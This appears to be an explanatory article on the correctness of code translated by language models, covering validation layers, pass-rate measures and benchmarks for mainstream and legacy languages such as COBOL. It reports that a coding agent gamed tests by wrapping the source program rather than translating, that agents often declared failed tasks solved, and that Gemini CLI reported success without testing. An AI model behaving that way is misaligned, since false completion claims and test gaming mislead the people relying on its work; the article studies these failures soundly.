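# How often code translated by language models is correct, and which checks catch the remaining errors

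## What a correct translation is and how errors are screened out

Code translation means rewriting a program in another programming language so that it still does the same job. The original is the source program, and its translation is the target program. Companies and laboratories translate code to move to a newer platform, to gain speed or memory safety, and often to leave a legacy language. Legacy languages, such as COBOL and Fortran 77, are old languages that important systems still use but few remaining experts know. Translating code by hand is slow and expensive. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent over 750 million US dollars and five years moving its platform from COBOL to Java, according to *CodeTransBenchmark* (Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues, 2026).

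Sometimes the target is a domain-specific language (DSL), a language or embedded library built for one class of problem. For example, Devito lets a scientist write finite-difference equations (approximations of differential equations on a grid) in Python and generates fast low-level loops from them. A translator from Fortran to Devito therefore has to recover the equations from the Fortran loops, which takes more than changing the loop syntax.

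Programmers have long had rule-based translators for the simpler cases. These tools apply hand-written rules, each of which maps a construct in the source language to its counterpart in the target language. They take a lot of work to extend and often produce awkward code, but an engineer can inspect the rule behind each line. A large language model generates the target program as text, without such rules, and may get the same function right on one attempt and wrong on the next. In *The New Compiler Stack*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude that any workflow that lets a model modify code directly needs a separate validation step, which a traditional deterministic compiler does not need.

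### Semantic equivalence

A translation is usually considered correct if it is semantically equivalent to the original code, which *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines as producing identical results for any given input. Taken literally, this definition is too strict. C leaves the effect of some operations undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, and Jiang and colleagues point out that a Rust version that removes the undefined behaviour is arguably better than the original, though not identical to it. A workable definition is that the translation produces the same outputs as the source program for all inputs where the source program has a defined and intended result.

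A program can also match the source program's outputs without being a translation. In *RepoMod-Bench*, Li, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) ran a preliminary trial on ten projects with coding agents, which are language models that can read files, run commands and revise their own work. One agent, Codex CLI, scored 99.5% on the tests but translated only three of the projects. For five others it wrote a wrapper that launched the source program, and for the remaining two it used external libraries or copied in existing projects. Li and colleagues then banned these shortcuts in the instructions.

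Nobody can check equivalence by trying every input. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible input pairs, and a machine testing a billion pairs a second would need more than 580 years to try them all. A test suite tries a few dozen or a few thousand. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call test suites an "(incomplete)" specification of the target code. *CodeMeepo* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating agents for translating whole projects, reports four behaviours of source programs that no test exercised, so a translation missing all four would have scored just as well.

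Testing also needs an oracle, a way of deciding whether an output is right. William Howden's 1981 survey of testing methods, quoted on the software-testing site DevelopSense, lists tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results and informal design documents as possible oracles. When none of these exists in a form a machine can use, a person has to judge each output. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, treats this as a bottleneck for automated testing in general. Translation has an advantage over most programming work because the source program can serve as the oracle. Differential testing runs the source and target programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs. Li and colleagues also use the source program to check their tests, and include a test suite in their benchmark only if the source program passes every test. The drawback is that a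 bug in the source program becomes part of the standard, so a target program that fixes the bug will fail.

### The usual order of checks

A validation layer is one check in a series that a translation must pass before anyone accepts it. Teams normally run the cheap layers first:

1. Parsing and compiling shows whether the text obeys the target language's grammar and, in a statically typed language, whether names and types fit together.
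2. Static analysis, which means checking code without running it, shows whether the code breaks any rule that somebody has written down, such as a list of permitted library calls.
3. Execution shows whether the program crashes or fails to finish on the inputs chosen.
4. Output comparison shows whether the results on those inputs match the oracle, either exactly or within a set tolerance.
5. Proof shows whether the program satisfies a formal statement of its behaviour on every input that the statement covers.
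6. Review shows whatever differences between the two programs a reader happens to notice, where the reader may be a person or an LLM judge (a language model asked to rate or approve a translation).

Most published studies run no further checks after comparing outputs. Kowalczuk and colleagues compile each translation, run it under a time limit, compare its output with the expected output, and classify each failure as a compilation error, a runtime error, a timeout or a test failure. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) uses nearly the same sequence but compares a checksum, a short number computed from the output, instead of the full output. Proof and review are less common and can work on smaller pieces of code. For example, the system in *MatchFixAgent* (2025) evaluates each pair of source and translated functions without waiting for the whole program to run.

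The order of the checks affects the error statistics. A program that does not compile never runs, so any logical errors in it go unrecorded. When a failed translation has several faults, Fan and colleagues count only the most severe, ranking syntax errors first and logical errors last. A large share of compiler errors in such a table therefore does not mean that logical errors are rare.

Silent errors matter most for the later layers. A program with a silent error compiles, runs and finishes normally but gives a wrong result. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model translating Python into C++ moved an assignment to the answer variable outside the loop it belonged in. The C++ program compiled but gave wrong answers. An exact comparison of outputs exposes such a mistake on any input where it changes the output. In numerical programs, however, even a correct translation may differ in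 the last digits, so a silent error can be mistaken for a rounding difference.

### Three rates that look alike

Studies of code translation report at least three different percentages, often under similar names. The first is the compile rate, the share of target programs that compile. The second is the share of individual tests passed. The third and strictest is the pass rate, the share of target programs that pass every test the study applies.

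The experiment by Li and colleagues shows how far apart these can be. Four combinations of agent and model each translated 21 open-source projects. The models were released in November and December 2025. The last column below comes from counting the projects with a perfect score in their results.

| Agent and model | Projects that build | Average share of tests passed | Projects passing every test |
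|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 100% | 48.2% | 4 of 21 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.2 | 100% | 43.0% | 4 of 21 |
| OpenCode, Opus 4.5 | 100% | 42.0% | 2 of 21 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.2 | 95.2% | 30.4% | 5 of 21 |

The problem looks solved only in the first column. The other two columns give different rankings. Codex CLI comes last on individual tests but first on finished projects, because it tended either to succeed completely or to fail badly.

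The compile rate is the least informative of the three measures for current systems. *ReCodeAgent* (2026) compares a new system with earlier tools on three collections of projects. Both produced code that compiled for every project, but the new system passed 86.5% of 2,107 tests and the earlier tools passed 25.7%. The study pools all its tests, so a project with hundreds of tests counts more than a project with ten. Li and colleagues average over projects instead, and this difference alone can change the overall figure.

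The share of individual tests passed can overstate or understate how correct translations are. If ten programs each fail one of their ten tests, the share of tests passed is 90%, but the pass rate is zero because no program passes every test. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a small bug had the opposite effect. An agent's 3,241-line Go version of a line-counting tool miscounted by one and passed only 3.6% of its tests, though most of the program may have been correct.

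Studies also use the same name for different measures. Fan and colleagues and Kowalczuk and colleagues use "Computational Accuracy" for the share of whole programs that pass their tests, while Jiang and colleagues describe it as a finer measure, at the level of single inputs and outputs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes every test, so it rises with k. Some studies also show the model the error messages and let it try again. These figures measure how well a tool can do when tests are available to pick out the good attempt, so they are not directly comparable with first-attempt rates.

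For programs with many possible inputs, "every test" can also mean different things. *Kaizen* (2026), a study of scientific and other high-performance code, counts a translation as correct only if it matches the original on all of a set of automatically varied inputs, within a stated error tolerance. A study that tested each program on only three hand-written examples could also report its result as the "share of programs passing every test".

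### Why whole projects are harder than single functions

Fan and colleagues compared translations of single methods with translations of whole classes. UniTrans, the best of the 11 systems they tested, produced single methods that compiled 96.0% of the time and passed every test 94.4% of the time. For whole classes, 89.4% compiled but only 24.8% passed every test. UniTrans relies on GPT-3.5, an old model, so these percentages are out of date. However, the pass rate of the newest model in the comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fell just as steeply, from 92.9% to 22.9%.

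Classes and projects are harder to translate correctly than single functions, partly because they contain more code that could be wrong and partly because their parts must fit together. In an invented example, if a model translated each function correctly with probability 0.98 and the mistakes were independent, a project of 50 functions would be entirely correct about 36% of the time and a project of 200 functions less than 2% of the time. Methods in a class also share fields, and each must use the types and signatures its callers expect. In a project, the dependencies between files, the build system and the configuration must agree too. One mistake can therefore make other functions fail. In *Project-Level C-to-Rust Translation via Pointer Knowledge Graphs* (2025), ten functions failed their tests because they called one wrongly translated function, and all ten passed as soon as someone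 repaired it.

Error messages help less when the parts of a program depend on each other. *DepWareTrans* (2026) tested file-by-file translation with and without feeding those messages back to the model. On a few small open-source projects, the feedback raised both compilation and test success to 100%. On a large industrial codebase, it raised compilation success from 22.1% to 38.2%, but test success only from 8.5% to 9.4%.

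It is less clear whether size itself causes the failures. Li and colleagues call it the strongest predictor of difficulty, because the average share of tests passed fell from 91.3% for projects under 10,000 lines to 66.9% for those between 10,000 and 50,000 and 15.3% for those above 50,000. *CodeMeepo* attributes the failures to coupling instead, since all the approaches it compared scored within one test of each other on the project with the flattest dependency graph. The two findings are compatible, because large projects tend to be more tightly coupled. Agents in Li and colleagues' study also failed tests because they often stopped early, implementing, for instance, only 10 to 12 of the 52 or more commands in a task manager.

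A failed translation may still be close to correct. The system in *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) produced compilable Rust for all 23 projects and fully passing translations for 10. A developer who had never seen the code then got 11 of the other 13 to pass fully, taking an average of four and a half hours on each.

### How many accepted translations are wrong

A team that uses a translator cares less about the pass rate than about what remains after the checks. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* names the two mistakes any oracle can make: a miss, where a faulty program passes, and a false alarm, where a good program fails. Both enter the calculation. Let p be the share of translations that are correct, m the share of wrong translations that slip through all the layers, and a the share of correct translations that the layers accept.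 Then

share of accepted translations that are wrong = (1 − p)m / ((1 − p)m + pa)

The numerator counts the wrong translations that get through, and the denominator counts everything that gets through.

This example applies the formula to invented numbers. Of 1,000 translations, 700 are correct (p = 0.7), and the checks accept all of these (a = 1). The compiler misses 60% of the 300 faulty ones, so 180 remain. The tests miss 20% of faulty programs, and if they also miss 20% of those 180, 36 remain. The team accepts 736 translations, of which 36, or 4.9%, are wrong.

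The tests' 20% miss rate may not hold for faulty programs that compile. The team may have measured it on faults that it planted deliberately, many of them crude, and the faults that get past the compiler could be harder to catch. If the same tests miss 50% of those programs, 90 of the 790 translations that pass both checks are wrong, or 11.4%. Multiplying the two separate miss rates leaves this out, because it assumes that the tests do as well on the faults the compiler misses as on any others.

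The quality of the translator matters just as much. If the layers stay the same (m = 0.12) but only a quarter of the translations are correct, roughly the level Fan and colleagues found for classes, 26% of the accepted programs are wrong. *Beyond Translation Accuracy* (2026) examines false failures, which are correct translations that an evaluation rejects because of, say, a wrong compiler flag. False failures lower a, so fewer correct programs are accepted. With the original translator, lowering a to 0.9 raises the share of accepted programs that are wrong from 4.9% to 5.4%.

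Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out when the miss rates of different checks can be multiplied. Each check has some probability of missing each fault. Averaged over all faults, the chance that two checks both miss equals the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance between their miss probabilities. If the same faults are hard for both checks, the covariance is positive and more faults survive than multiplication predicts, while fewer survive if the hard faults differ. Running the same kind of check twice never leaves fewer faults than multiplication predicts, because a fault that escaped the first time is probably a hard one for that check.

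They illustrated this with railway signalling software. Students searched two programs, each with eight planted faults, either by reading the code (27 students) or by testing it (36 students). In the second program, the two methods tended to miss different faults. One fault was missed by 15% of the readers and 94% of the testers, and another by 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers. Two rounds of reading would leave an estimated 25.3% of the faults, two rounds of testing 32.9%, and one round of each 17.9%, which is less than the 21.7% expected if the two methods missed faults independently. In the first program, the methods had a slight tendency to miss the same faults, and combining them would leave 19.9%, against 19.4% expected under independence. Another check helps only as far as it catches faults that the existing checks miss. Eight faults per program are few for such precise figures,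 but the mathematics does not depend on them.

Programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1985) ran a million tests on 27 versions of one program, written independently at two universities. The individual versions were extremely reliable, but several failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two translations of one source program can also share a mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than their separate error rates suggest.

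## Pass rates for translation between mainstream languages

In 2023, language models failed to correctly translate more than half of the short programs researchers gave them. By November 2026, the best model's translations of much larger programs passed about 87% of the hidden tests, but the share of programs that passed every test was far lower.

### Vals AI's Code Migration benchmark

Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) is a private benchmark from a company that evaluates language models. Its first part has 30 open-source command-line programs, each written in Python, Java, Kotlin, Rust or C++. The model must rewrite each program in the other four languages, which makes 120 tasks. The second part has ten COBOL programs to rewrite in Java. Some of these are open-source, and Vals AI built the others for the benchmark.

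The model works offline with the source program and a set of instructions. It submits the translated program and a Dockerfile, which the grader uses to build a runnable copy. The grader then runs tests the model never sees, roughly 100 to 400 for each command-line task. A separate checker gives zero to any submission that wraps the original executable, copies reference files, hard-codes the expected outputs or is in the wrong language.

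The "accuracy" on the leaderboard is the average share of hidden tests passed. Vals AI first averages each command-line program's results over its four target languages, then weights all 40 source programs equally, so command-line programs make up three quarters of the score and COBOL programs one quarter. Code quality does not affect the score, but Vals AI separately rates the readability, documentation, file structure and style of the command-line translations.

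On 29 October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the first version of the benchmark with 69.83%, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 68.17% and GPT-6 Astra with 67.74%. Claude Fable 5, which led when the benchmark came out earlier in the year, had 55.06%. The order of the top three means little because each source program counts for 2.5% of the total and only 2.1 points separate first place from third, so a single program could reverse it.

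Vals AI has replaced this version with v1.1, which has revised tests and a new agent harness (the software through which a model reads files and runs commands). The release scores in the table come from Vals AI's announcements page, *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks*. The November scores come from its *Vals Index* (2026) and cover all the COBOL tasks but only 50 of the command-line tasks. Scores on this subset differ from the full result by an average of 1.4 points.

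| Model | v1, 29 October | v1.1 at release | v1.1 subset, 25 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.83% | 86.88% | 87.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | 85.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | – | – | 85.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.65% | 81.01% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.74% | 80.58% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.17% | – | 74.4% |

Sonnet 5.5 scores 17 points higher on v1.1 than on v1, a larger gap than its 15-point lead over Fable 5 on v1. The harness and the tests both changed between versions, so it is impossible to tell from the scores alone which change caused the increase.

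The COBOL results suggest that the tests were part of the reason. When Vals AI launched the benchmark, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 shared first place on COBOL with 70.0%. For later models, the COBOL score can be calculated from the weights as four times the overall score minus three times the command-line score. For Sonnet 5.5 this is 4 × 69.83 − 3 × 69.8, or about 70%. The same calculation gives 70%, within rounding, for about two dozen of the 79 models on the v1 leaderboard, and no model scores higher. Even Mistral Large 4 reaches 70%, although it passes only 17.4% of the tests on the command-line programs.

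With ten programs, a ceiling at 70% probably means that the good models translate seven perfectly and that the other three score zero with every model. Several of the lower scores also fall near multiples of ten, such as 60% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 40% for Fable 5. The three programs may be too hard for every model, or their tests may be faulty. If v1.1 repaired faulty tests for all three, that could account for up to 7.5 points of Sonnet 5.5's gain.

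### Whole repositories that pass every test

For the command-line part of v1, Vals AI also counted the tasks on which models passed at least a given share of the tests. GPT-6 Astra is still the leader in this analysis, so it appears to predate Sonnet 5.5's result.

| Model | At least 50% of tests | At least 65% of tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 89 of 120 | 78 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
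| Claude Fable 5 | 73 of 120 | 64 of 120 | 6 of 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 of 120 | 51 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64 of 120 | 48 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The best pass rate in the strict sense was 5%, achieved by a model with a lower average than GPT-6 Astra. Similarly, among the agents that Li and colleagues tested, the one with the lowest average finished the most projects.

A perfect score is a harsh standard when a task has hundreds of tests, because a single faulty test can prevent every model from reaching it. The v1 figures may therefore understate how many translations were correct.

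Current models also do badly at the related task of stack migration, which means moving a whole repository to different technologies, though not necessarily to a different programming language. In *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026), eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, made 520 attempts at 20 such tasks. Only 5.4% of the attempts, or about 28, produced a fully accepted solution, and 13 of the tasks had none. *SWE Refactor Bench* argues that behavioural tests alone are not enough to judge a stack migration, so its standard of acceptance may be stricter than Vals AI's.

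In a migration, a translated program that passes 90% of its tests may save months of work, but somebody still has to find and fix the remaining errors. If nobody is going to do that, only the share of complete translations matters.

### Short programs, before and after repair

Short programs have no build system and few dependencies, so a failure is more likely to come from the translation itself. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on such programs, choosing models small enough for a company to run on its own hardware. Most of the programs came from CodeNet and AVATAR, two public collections of programming-contest solutions. A third set, BitHacks, has 14 small tasks that the researchers completed by hand. The models translated from Go, Java and Python into those three languages plus C# and Rust, in 12 combinations. Each model made about 4,200 translations with the main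 prompt, and a translation counted as correct only if it passed all its tests.

The study dates from September 2026, but its models came out in 2023 (Mistral 7B and Mixtral) and 2024 (Codestral, Llama 3 and Phi-3). The researchers also ran them in a compressed form, with about 5.5 bits per weight, which may have changed the results slightly. The rates therefore describe small, older models and don't show what current models can do.

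Codestral, a 22-billion-parameter model trained for code, did best, with 56.29% correct on the first attempt. The next best, Dolphin-Mixtral, had 27.53%, and the weakest, Dolphin-Phi-2, had 3.77%.

The researchers then gave five of the models one chance to repair their failures. For a compile error or a crash, the model received the error message. For a wrong output, it received the input along with the expected and actual outputs. This is how Codestral's results changed:

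| Outcome | First attempt | After one repair round |
|---|---|---|
| Passes every test | 56.29% | 70.33% |
| Does not compile | 13.89% | 8.72% |
| Crashes or times out | 20.23% | 12.94% |
| Finishes with a wrong output | 9.58% | 8.01% |

The repair round turned about a third of Codestral's 1,834 failures into passes. Compile errors and crashes each fell by more than a third, but wrong outputs fell by only a sixth. Wrong outputs, the silent errors, therefore rose from 22% of failures before the repair round to 27% after it.

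One reason for the shift is that a compile error can hide a logical error. For example, a Go program with unused imports or variables won't compile. Codestral often removed them, and some of the programs then compiled but gave wrong answers. Such a program moves to a different row of the table but is still incorrect. Compiler feedback is also more specific, because it usually identifies the faulty line, while a wrong output shows only that there is a fault somewhere.

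The other models gained less. Mixtral's success rate rose from 23.14% to 33.20%, and Mistral's only from 8.51% to 11.65%. Dolphin-Mistral's repairs broke some programs. On AVATAR, the share of its translations that failed to compile rose from 51.18% to 70.79%, though its success rate also rose by about one percentage point.

The rates after repair are weaker evidence than the first-attempt rates because the same tests supplied both the feedback and the final score. A model that has seen the expected output for a failing input could pass by hard-coding that output. Kowalczuk and colleagues do not report any model doing this, but a second set of tests, withheld until the end, would have shown whether any did.

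The target language made a large difference. Codestral succeeded about 77% of the time when translating into Java and about 42% when translating into Go. Vals AI found hardly any difference in its command-line tasks, where models passed an average of between 21.90% of tests for Rust and 23.13% for Java. Its benchmark leaves out Go, but Rust was also among the hardest targets for the older models. The agents in Vals AI's tasks can probably compile their code and fix the errors before submitting it, which would remove much of the disadvantage of targeting a language with a strict compiler.

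### Correct translations counted as failures

An evaluation has to separate the code from the rest of a model's output before it can run the translation. Kowalczuk and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on the same outputs. Codestral scored 23.68% when they only stripped the markers around code blocks, and 53.30% when they also removed lines that opened with typical phrases of a plain-English explanation. It scored 56.29% with their most flexible method, which also rates how much each line looks like code and repairs missing markers. The simplest method would therefore have counted more than half of Codestral's correct translations as failures. Llama 3 scored 0% with a method that assumed a fixed answer format and 17.91% with the flexible one.

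*Beyond Translation Accuracy*, from May 2026, looks for other false failures of this kind. It covers 6,164 translations between C, C++, Java, Python and Go, using CodeNet, AVATAR and a third collection, EvalPlus. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, failed on about 600 of them, a measured pass rate of roughly 90%. The researchers inspected 150 of these failures by hand. Without changing the translated code, they corrected the evaluation settings, such as the compile command, the linked libraries or the time limit. If the program then compiled and passed, they attributed the failure to the evaluation.

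Several of the causes were mundane:

- Many C programs need an extra flag to link a library, for example `-lm` for mathematical functions. Evaluation scripts often leave it out, and a correct program then fails to build.
- Some benchmarks keep the time limit of the source program. A correct Python translation of a fast C++ program can run out of time simply because Python is slower.
- EvalPlus has its tests in Python, so the researchers had a language model convert them to Java. The conversion introduced errors in about 5–10% of the 164 cases, and correct translations failed the faulty tests.

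Other cases are harder to classify. Some translations contained a correct function but no code to call it, so they ran and printed nothing. The researchers attributed these failures to the model, although a simple automatic check could catch and correct them. Such a translation is good enough for a user who only needs the function, but not for one who needs a working program.

The study does not report how many of the 150 failures were correct translations wrongly counted as failures, though its abstract calls the number significant. If a third of GPT-4o's 600 failures were false in this way, its pass rate would rise from about 90% to 93.5%, and even if all of them were, it would rise by only about ten points. Such false failures therefore cannot explain why one model scores 20% and another 90% under the same evaluation, unless the evaluation handles their answers very differently. They matter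 more as models improve, because they make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

The three annotators each inspected a separate set of cases, so the study could not measure how often they would have agreed. This matters more for time limits, where somebody has to decide how much extra time is fair, than for missing flags, where adding the flag shows whether the program passes.

### Short programs, public tests and training data

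Benchmarks that run the translated program are good for comparing models under the same conditions. A wrong output on a valid test is firm evidence of a fault, but a pass is weaker evidence because it depends on how thorough the tests are. Codestral's first-attempt pass rate was 61.31% on CodeNet but only 49.66% on AVATAR, which has more tests per program. Wrong outputs were about twice as common on AVATAR (13.48% against 6.61%), and some of the faults behind them might have gone undetected with CodeNet's fewer tests. The difference in tests cannot explain the whole gap, because compile errors were also more frequent on AVATAR.

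The programs in these collections are also easier than most real code. A contest program reads input, computes an answer and prints it. It rarely uses a database, a configuration file or another team's library. Kowalczuk and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on what such models can do in practice. The short programs also leave little room for newer models to improve. The 2024 version of GPT-4o already passed about 90% of them, and some of its recorded failures were actually correct translations, so a better model could gain only a few points.

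A model may also have been trained on the answers to public test sets. Contest problems often have published solutions in many languages, and AVATAR pairs Java and Python solutions to the same problem. A model that has memorized the Python solution can produce it without translating the Java program. Its correct answer is then poor evidence of how well it would translate code that wasn't in its training data.

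BitHacks was partly meant to check for this, since the researchers had recently written its programs by hand. Codestral scored 55.36% on it, almost the same as its overall rate, so there is no sign that memory inflated the other results. The check is weak, though, because it covers only 56 translations, which leaves a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and because the tasks adapt a well-known public collection of C programming tricks.

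The hidden tests in Vals AI's benchmark stop a model from memorising the expected outputs, but the 30 command-line programs are open-source, so models may have trained on their code and, for popular tools, on existing versions in other languages. A bank's internal code is unlikely to be in any training set, so a model could do worse on it than on an open-source program of the same size and difficulty. Measuring that difference would require a benchmark of programs whose code has never been online.

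## Pass rates for COBOL, Fortran and other legacy languages

Published results vary even more for legacy languages than for mainstream ones. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97.9% on the company's own test of moving COBOL programs to modern languages. In April 2026, the best of 12 combinations of model and agent solved 42.5% of the tasks in Legacy-Bench, a benchmark of work on old code. Agents did worst on the translation tasks.

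### What makes legacy code hard to translate

Models learn a programming language mainly from public code. Plenty of COBOL exists, but little of it is public because it sits inside companies. *Cross-Lingual Transfer in Programming Languages* (2025) therefore counts COBOL as a low-resource language, along with much younger ones such as Rust and Swift. COBOL supports more than 40% of online banking systems, according to OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* (19 October 2026).

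An early test suggests that the shortage of examples does hold models back. In *Evaluating LLMs on COBOL*, BloopAI converted 146 Python problems into COBOL, with an average of six tests each, and counted a solution as correct only if it passed all of them. BloopAI also trained versions of CodeLlama, an open model, specifically to write COBOL, and they outperformed GPT-4, which was a much stronger model in general. However, this test measures how well a model writes COBOL, and a model translating out of COBOL only has to read it.

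IBM's *What is COBOL modernization?* describes the documentation of COBOL systems as often insufficient or outdated. OpenAI adds that the original developers may have left and that important business rules may exist only in the code. A person or model translating the code then can't tell whether an odd condition is a rule or a mistake. Suppose an insurance program sets the deductible to zero for all policies numbered below 40000. The line could be left over from an old test, or it could carry out a promise to the customers of a company the insurer bought. If a model drops the line as unnecessary, the translated program will still pass every test that doesn't include one of those policies.

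COBOL also fixes the layout of its data digit by digit, using a PICTURE clause (`PIC`) to declare the form of each field. For example, `PIC 9(5)V99` means five digits, an implied decimal point and two more digits, so the stored characters 0012550 stand for 125.50. If a program moves 123,456.78 into this field, COBOL drops the first digit and stores 23,456.78 without an error message. A Java version with an ordinary decimal type would keep the whole amount. That is usually safer, but it changes the program's behavior and gives wrong results if a programmer relied on the field to cut off leading digits, as in a counter that restarts from zero.

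Other differences come from the way mainframes store numbers and text. The packed decimal format, called COMP-3, puts two digits in each byte and the sign in the last half-byte, so +125.50 takes three bytes (12 55 0C in hexadecimal). Text is usually in EBCDIC, which places letters before digits, whereas ASCII places digits first. A translated program that sorts customer codes such as A12 and 7B4 may therefore list them in a different order.

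Many of these programs exchange files of fixed-width records, in which the receiving program finds each field by its position. If one field is a byte short, the receiving program misreads everything after it. One Legacy-Bench task uses a COBOL system that calculates charges for the use of railway cars. The agent has to repair four modules, write a fifth, and produce three output files with records of exactly 52 or 44 bytes, in EBCDIC with packed decimals.

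COBOL programs give little sign of what went wrong. A COBOL program that puts the wrong digits in a packed field keeps running, whereas a faulty Java program often stops with a stack trace, a list of the calls that led to the failure. Moving to Java solves only part of this problem, because a Java program that calculates a deduction incorrectly doesn't crash either.

### OpenAI's COBOL migration test

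In OpenAI's COBOL evaluation, a model must translate existing programs into C++, Java, Kotlin, Python or Rust without changing their behaviour. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97.9%. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra*, reports that OpenAI released the evaluation together with MultiLangBench, which tests whether a model can build a database engine from scratch in each of 20 languages, and that GPT-6 Astra passed an average of 87.4% of the MultiLangBench tests.

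The COBOL result is the highest in this field, and it comes from a company testing its own model on its own evaluation. The same model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scores 65.12% overall on the first version of Vals AI's Code Migration benchmark, where no model passed more than about 70% of the hidden tests for the ten COBOL programs. Its two COBOL scores therefore differ by at least 28 points, and progress between model generations can't explain the difference because both scores are for the same model.

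The two results could still be compatible. If the 70% ceiling comes from faulty tests for three of Vals AI's programs, GPT-6.1 Sol might translate nearly every program that has sound tests. Alternatively, those three programs may be harder than almost anything in OpenAI's set.

Even 97.9% leaves a lot of checking to do in a large migration. If it were the share of programs translated correctly, a bank moving 5,000 similar programs would have about 105 faulty ones without knowing which they were.

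### Legacy-Bench

Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes (2026), in *Legacy-Bench*, tested agents on several hundred tasks in old languages. They work for Factory, which sells a coding agent called Droid, so this is a vendor's benchmark too. Each task gives the agent written instructions and a working environment with source files and data. Hidden tests then decide whether the agent has solved it. COBOL and Java 7 make up more than three quarters of the tasks:

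| Language | Share of tasks | Examples of the work |
|---|---|---|
| COBOL | 46% | Payroll, insurance claims, financial settlement |
| Java 7 | 32% | Telephone billing records, warehouse logistics |
| BASIC | 6% | Accounting, data processing |
| C89 | 5% | Systems programming, communication protocols |
| Fortran | 5% | Physics simulation, numerical methods |
| Assembly | 5% | Firmware parsing, hardware simulation |

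The tasks include bug fixes, new functions and translations into another language. The overall results, from 16.9% to 42.5%, cover all of these, so they do not measure translation alone. The same models score above 70% on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, two benchmarks of modern programming work.

GPT-5.3-Codex had the best overall result and the highest COBOL score, solving 34.8% of the COBOL tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 matched it on Java 7, where both solved 54.2% of the tasks, but had the lowest COBOL score, at 18.1%. A model's pass rate in one legacy language is therefore a poor predictor of its pass rate in another. Of the 44 tasks that no model solved, 31 were in COBOL.

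#### A payroll program with one wrong deduction

In a typical failure, from one of the bug-fixing tasks, an agent had to repair a COBOL payroll program, and its version calculated a health deduction of 275 dollars instead of 125, which also made the totals that depended on it wrong. The program still compiled, ran and printed a payroll that looked normal, and it passed 24 of the 29 tests.

This is a silent error. The repair scores 83% by the share of tests passed but zero by the pass rate, which probably better reflects the harm to an employee who loses 150 dollars. A mostly successful test run is weak evidence that a program is usable. Many payroll fields don't depend on the health deduction, so tests of those fields pass whether or not the deduction is right.

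The agent had no signal that anything was wrong and moved on. This was typical, since in 97% of all failures the agent treated the task as solved. The formula for accepted translations gives the share of wrong solutions among those an agent reports as finished. For the best combination (p = 0.425), about 57% are wrong if the agent accepts all its correct solutions (a = 1) and misses 97% of its wrong ones (m = 0.97). For the weakest combination (p = 0.169), the same assumptions give 83%. These are rough estimates because the 97% is an average over all the combinations, but an agent's statement that it has finished adds almost no evidence that its solution is correct.

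#### Translation compared with other tasks

Tchourakov and colleagues found that agents solved bug-fixing tasks about twice as often as tasks that required new code, and solved new-code tasks about twice as often as migrations. This pattern held for every model, though the ratios varied. At these ratios, an agent that fixed every bug would complete only about 25% of migrations. No model came close to fixing every bug, so the true migration rate is probably well below 25%.

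Migrations from Fortran to C++ worked fairly often, but migrations from COBOL to Java, Rust or C++ rarely did. GLM-5 tied for the best Fortran-to-C++ result, with 67%. That percentage may be based on very few cases, because Fortran accounts for only 5% of all tasks and only some of those are migrations.

Tchourakov and colleagues attribute the Fortran result to the target language. Agents write C++ well and can check their work in it. They were also far better at turning Fortran into C++ than at writing new Fortran, so reading old code seems easier for them than writing it. But the target language can't be the whole explanation, because migrations from COBOL to C++ mostly fail. Something about the COBOL programs must also matter, likely their data formats. A Fortran task might require a fluid simulation with numerically equivalent results, while a COBOL task is more likely to require files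 that match byte for byte.

The failures fit this explanation. The most common kind was a small logic error in a nearly correct program, as in the payroll case. Almost as often, an agent handled the usual cases but left out others. One parser, for example, handled only five of seven special character codes in HTML. Many other programs had correct logic but formatted their output incorrectly, and in a few the output was wrong by a single byte. Misreading the instructions was the least common kind of failure.

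It is debatable whether all of these should count as failures. A missing line break at the end of a file may not bother a human reader, but a field that is one byte short can corrupt a payment if another program reads the file by position. A strict comparison is therefore reasonable for programs whose output is read by other programs.

#### How far the results carry

Each score depends partly on the agent software, not just the model. Gemini CLI, Google's agent, reported success on three tasks without compiling and testing its code, and it failed at least two more because a bug made it reject valid commands. Factory found that its agent, Droid, consistently did better than the model makers' own agents when both used the same model. That may well be true, but Factory designed the test and has a commercial interest in the result.

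The tasks run on ordinary computers with GnuCOBOL, a free compiler, and only approximate mainframe features such as job scheduling and transaction processing. Each agent had one attempt per task. The scores would probably be higher with more attempts and lower on a real mainframe, where programmers often have to submit batch jobs through a restricted terminal.

### Fortran to C++

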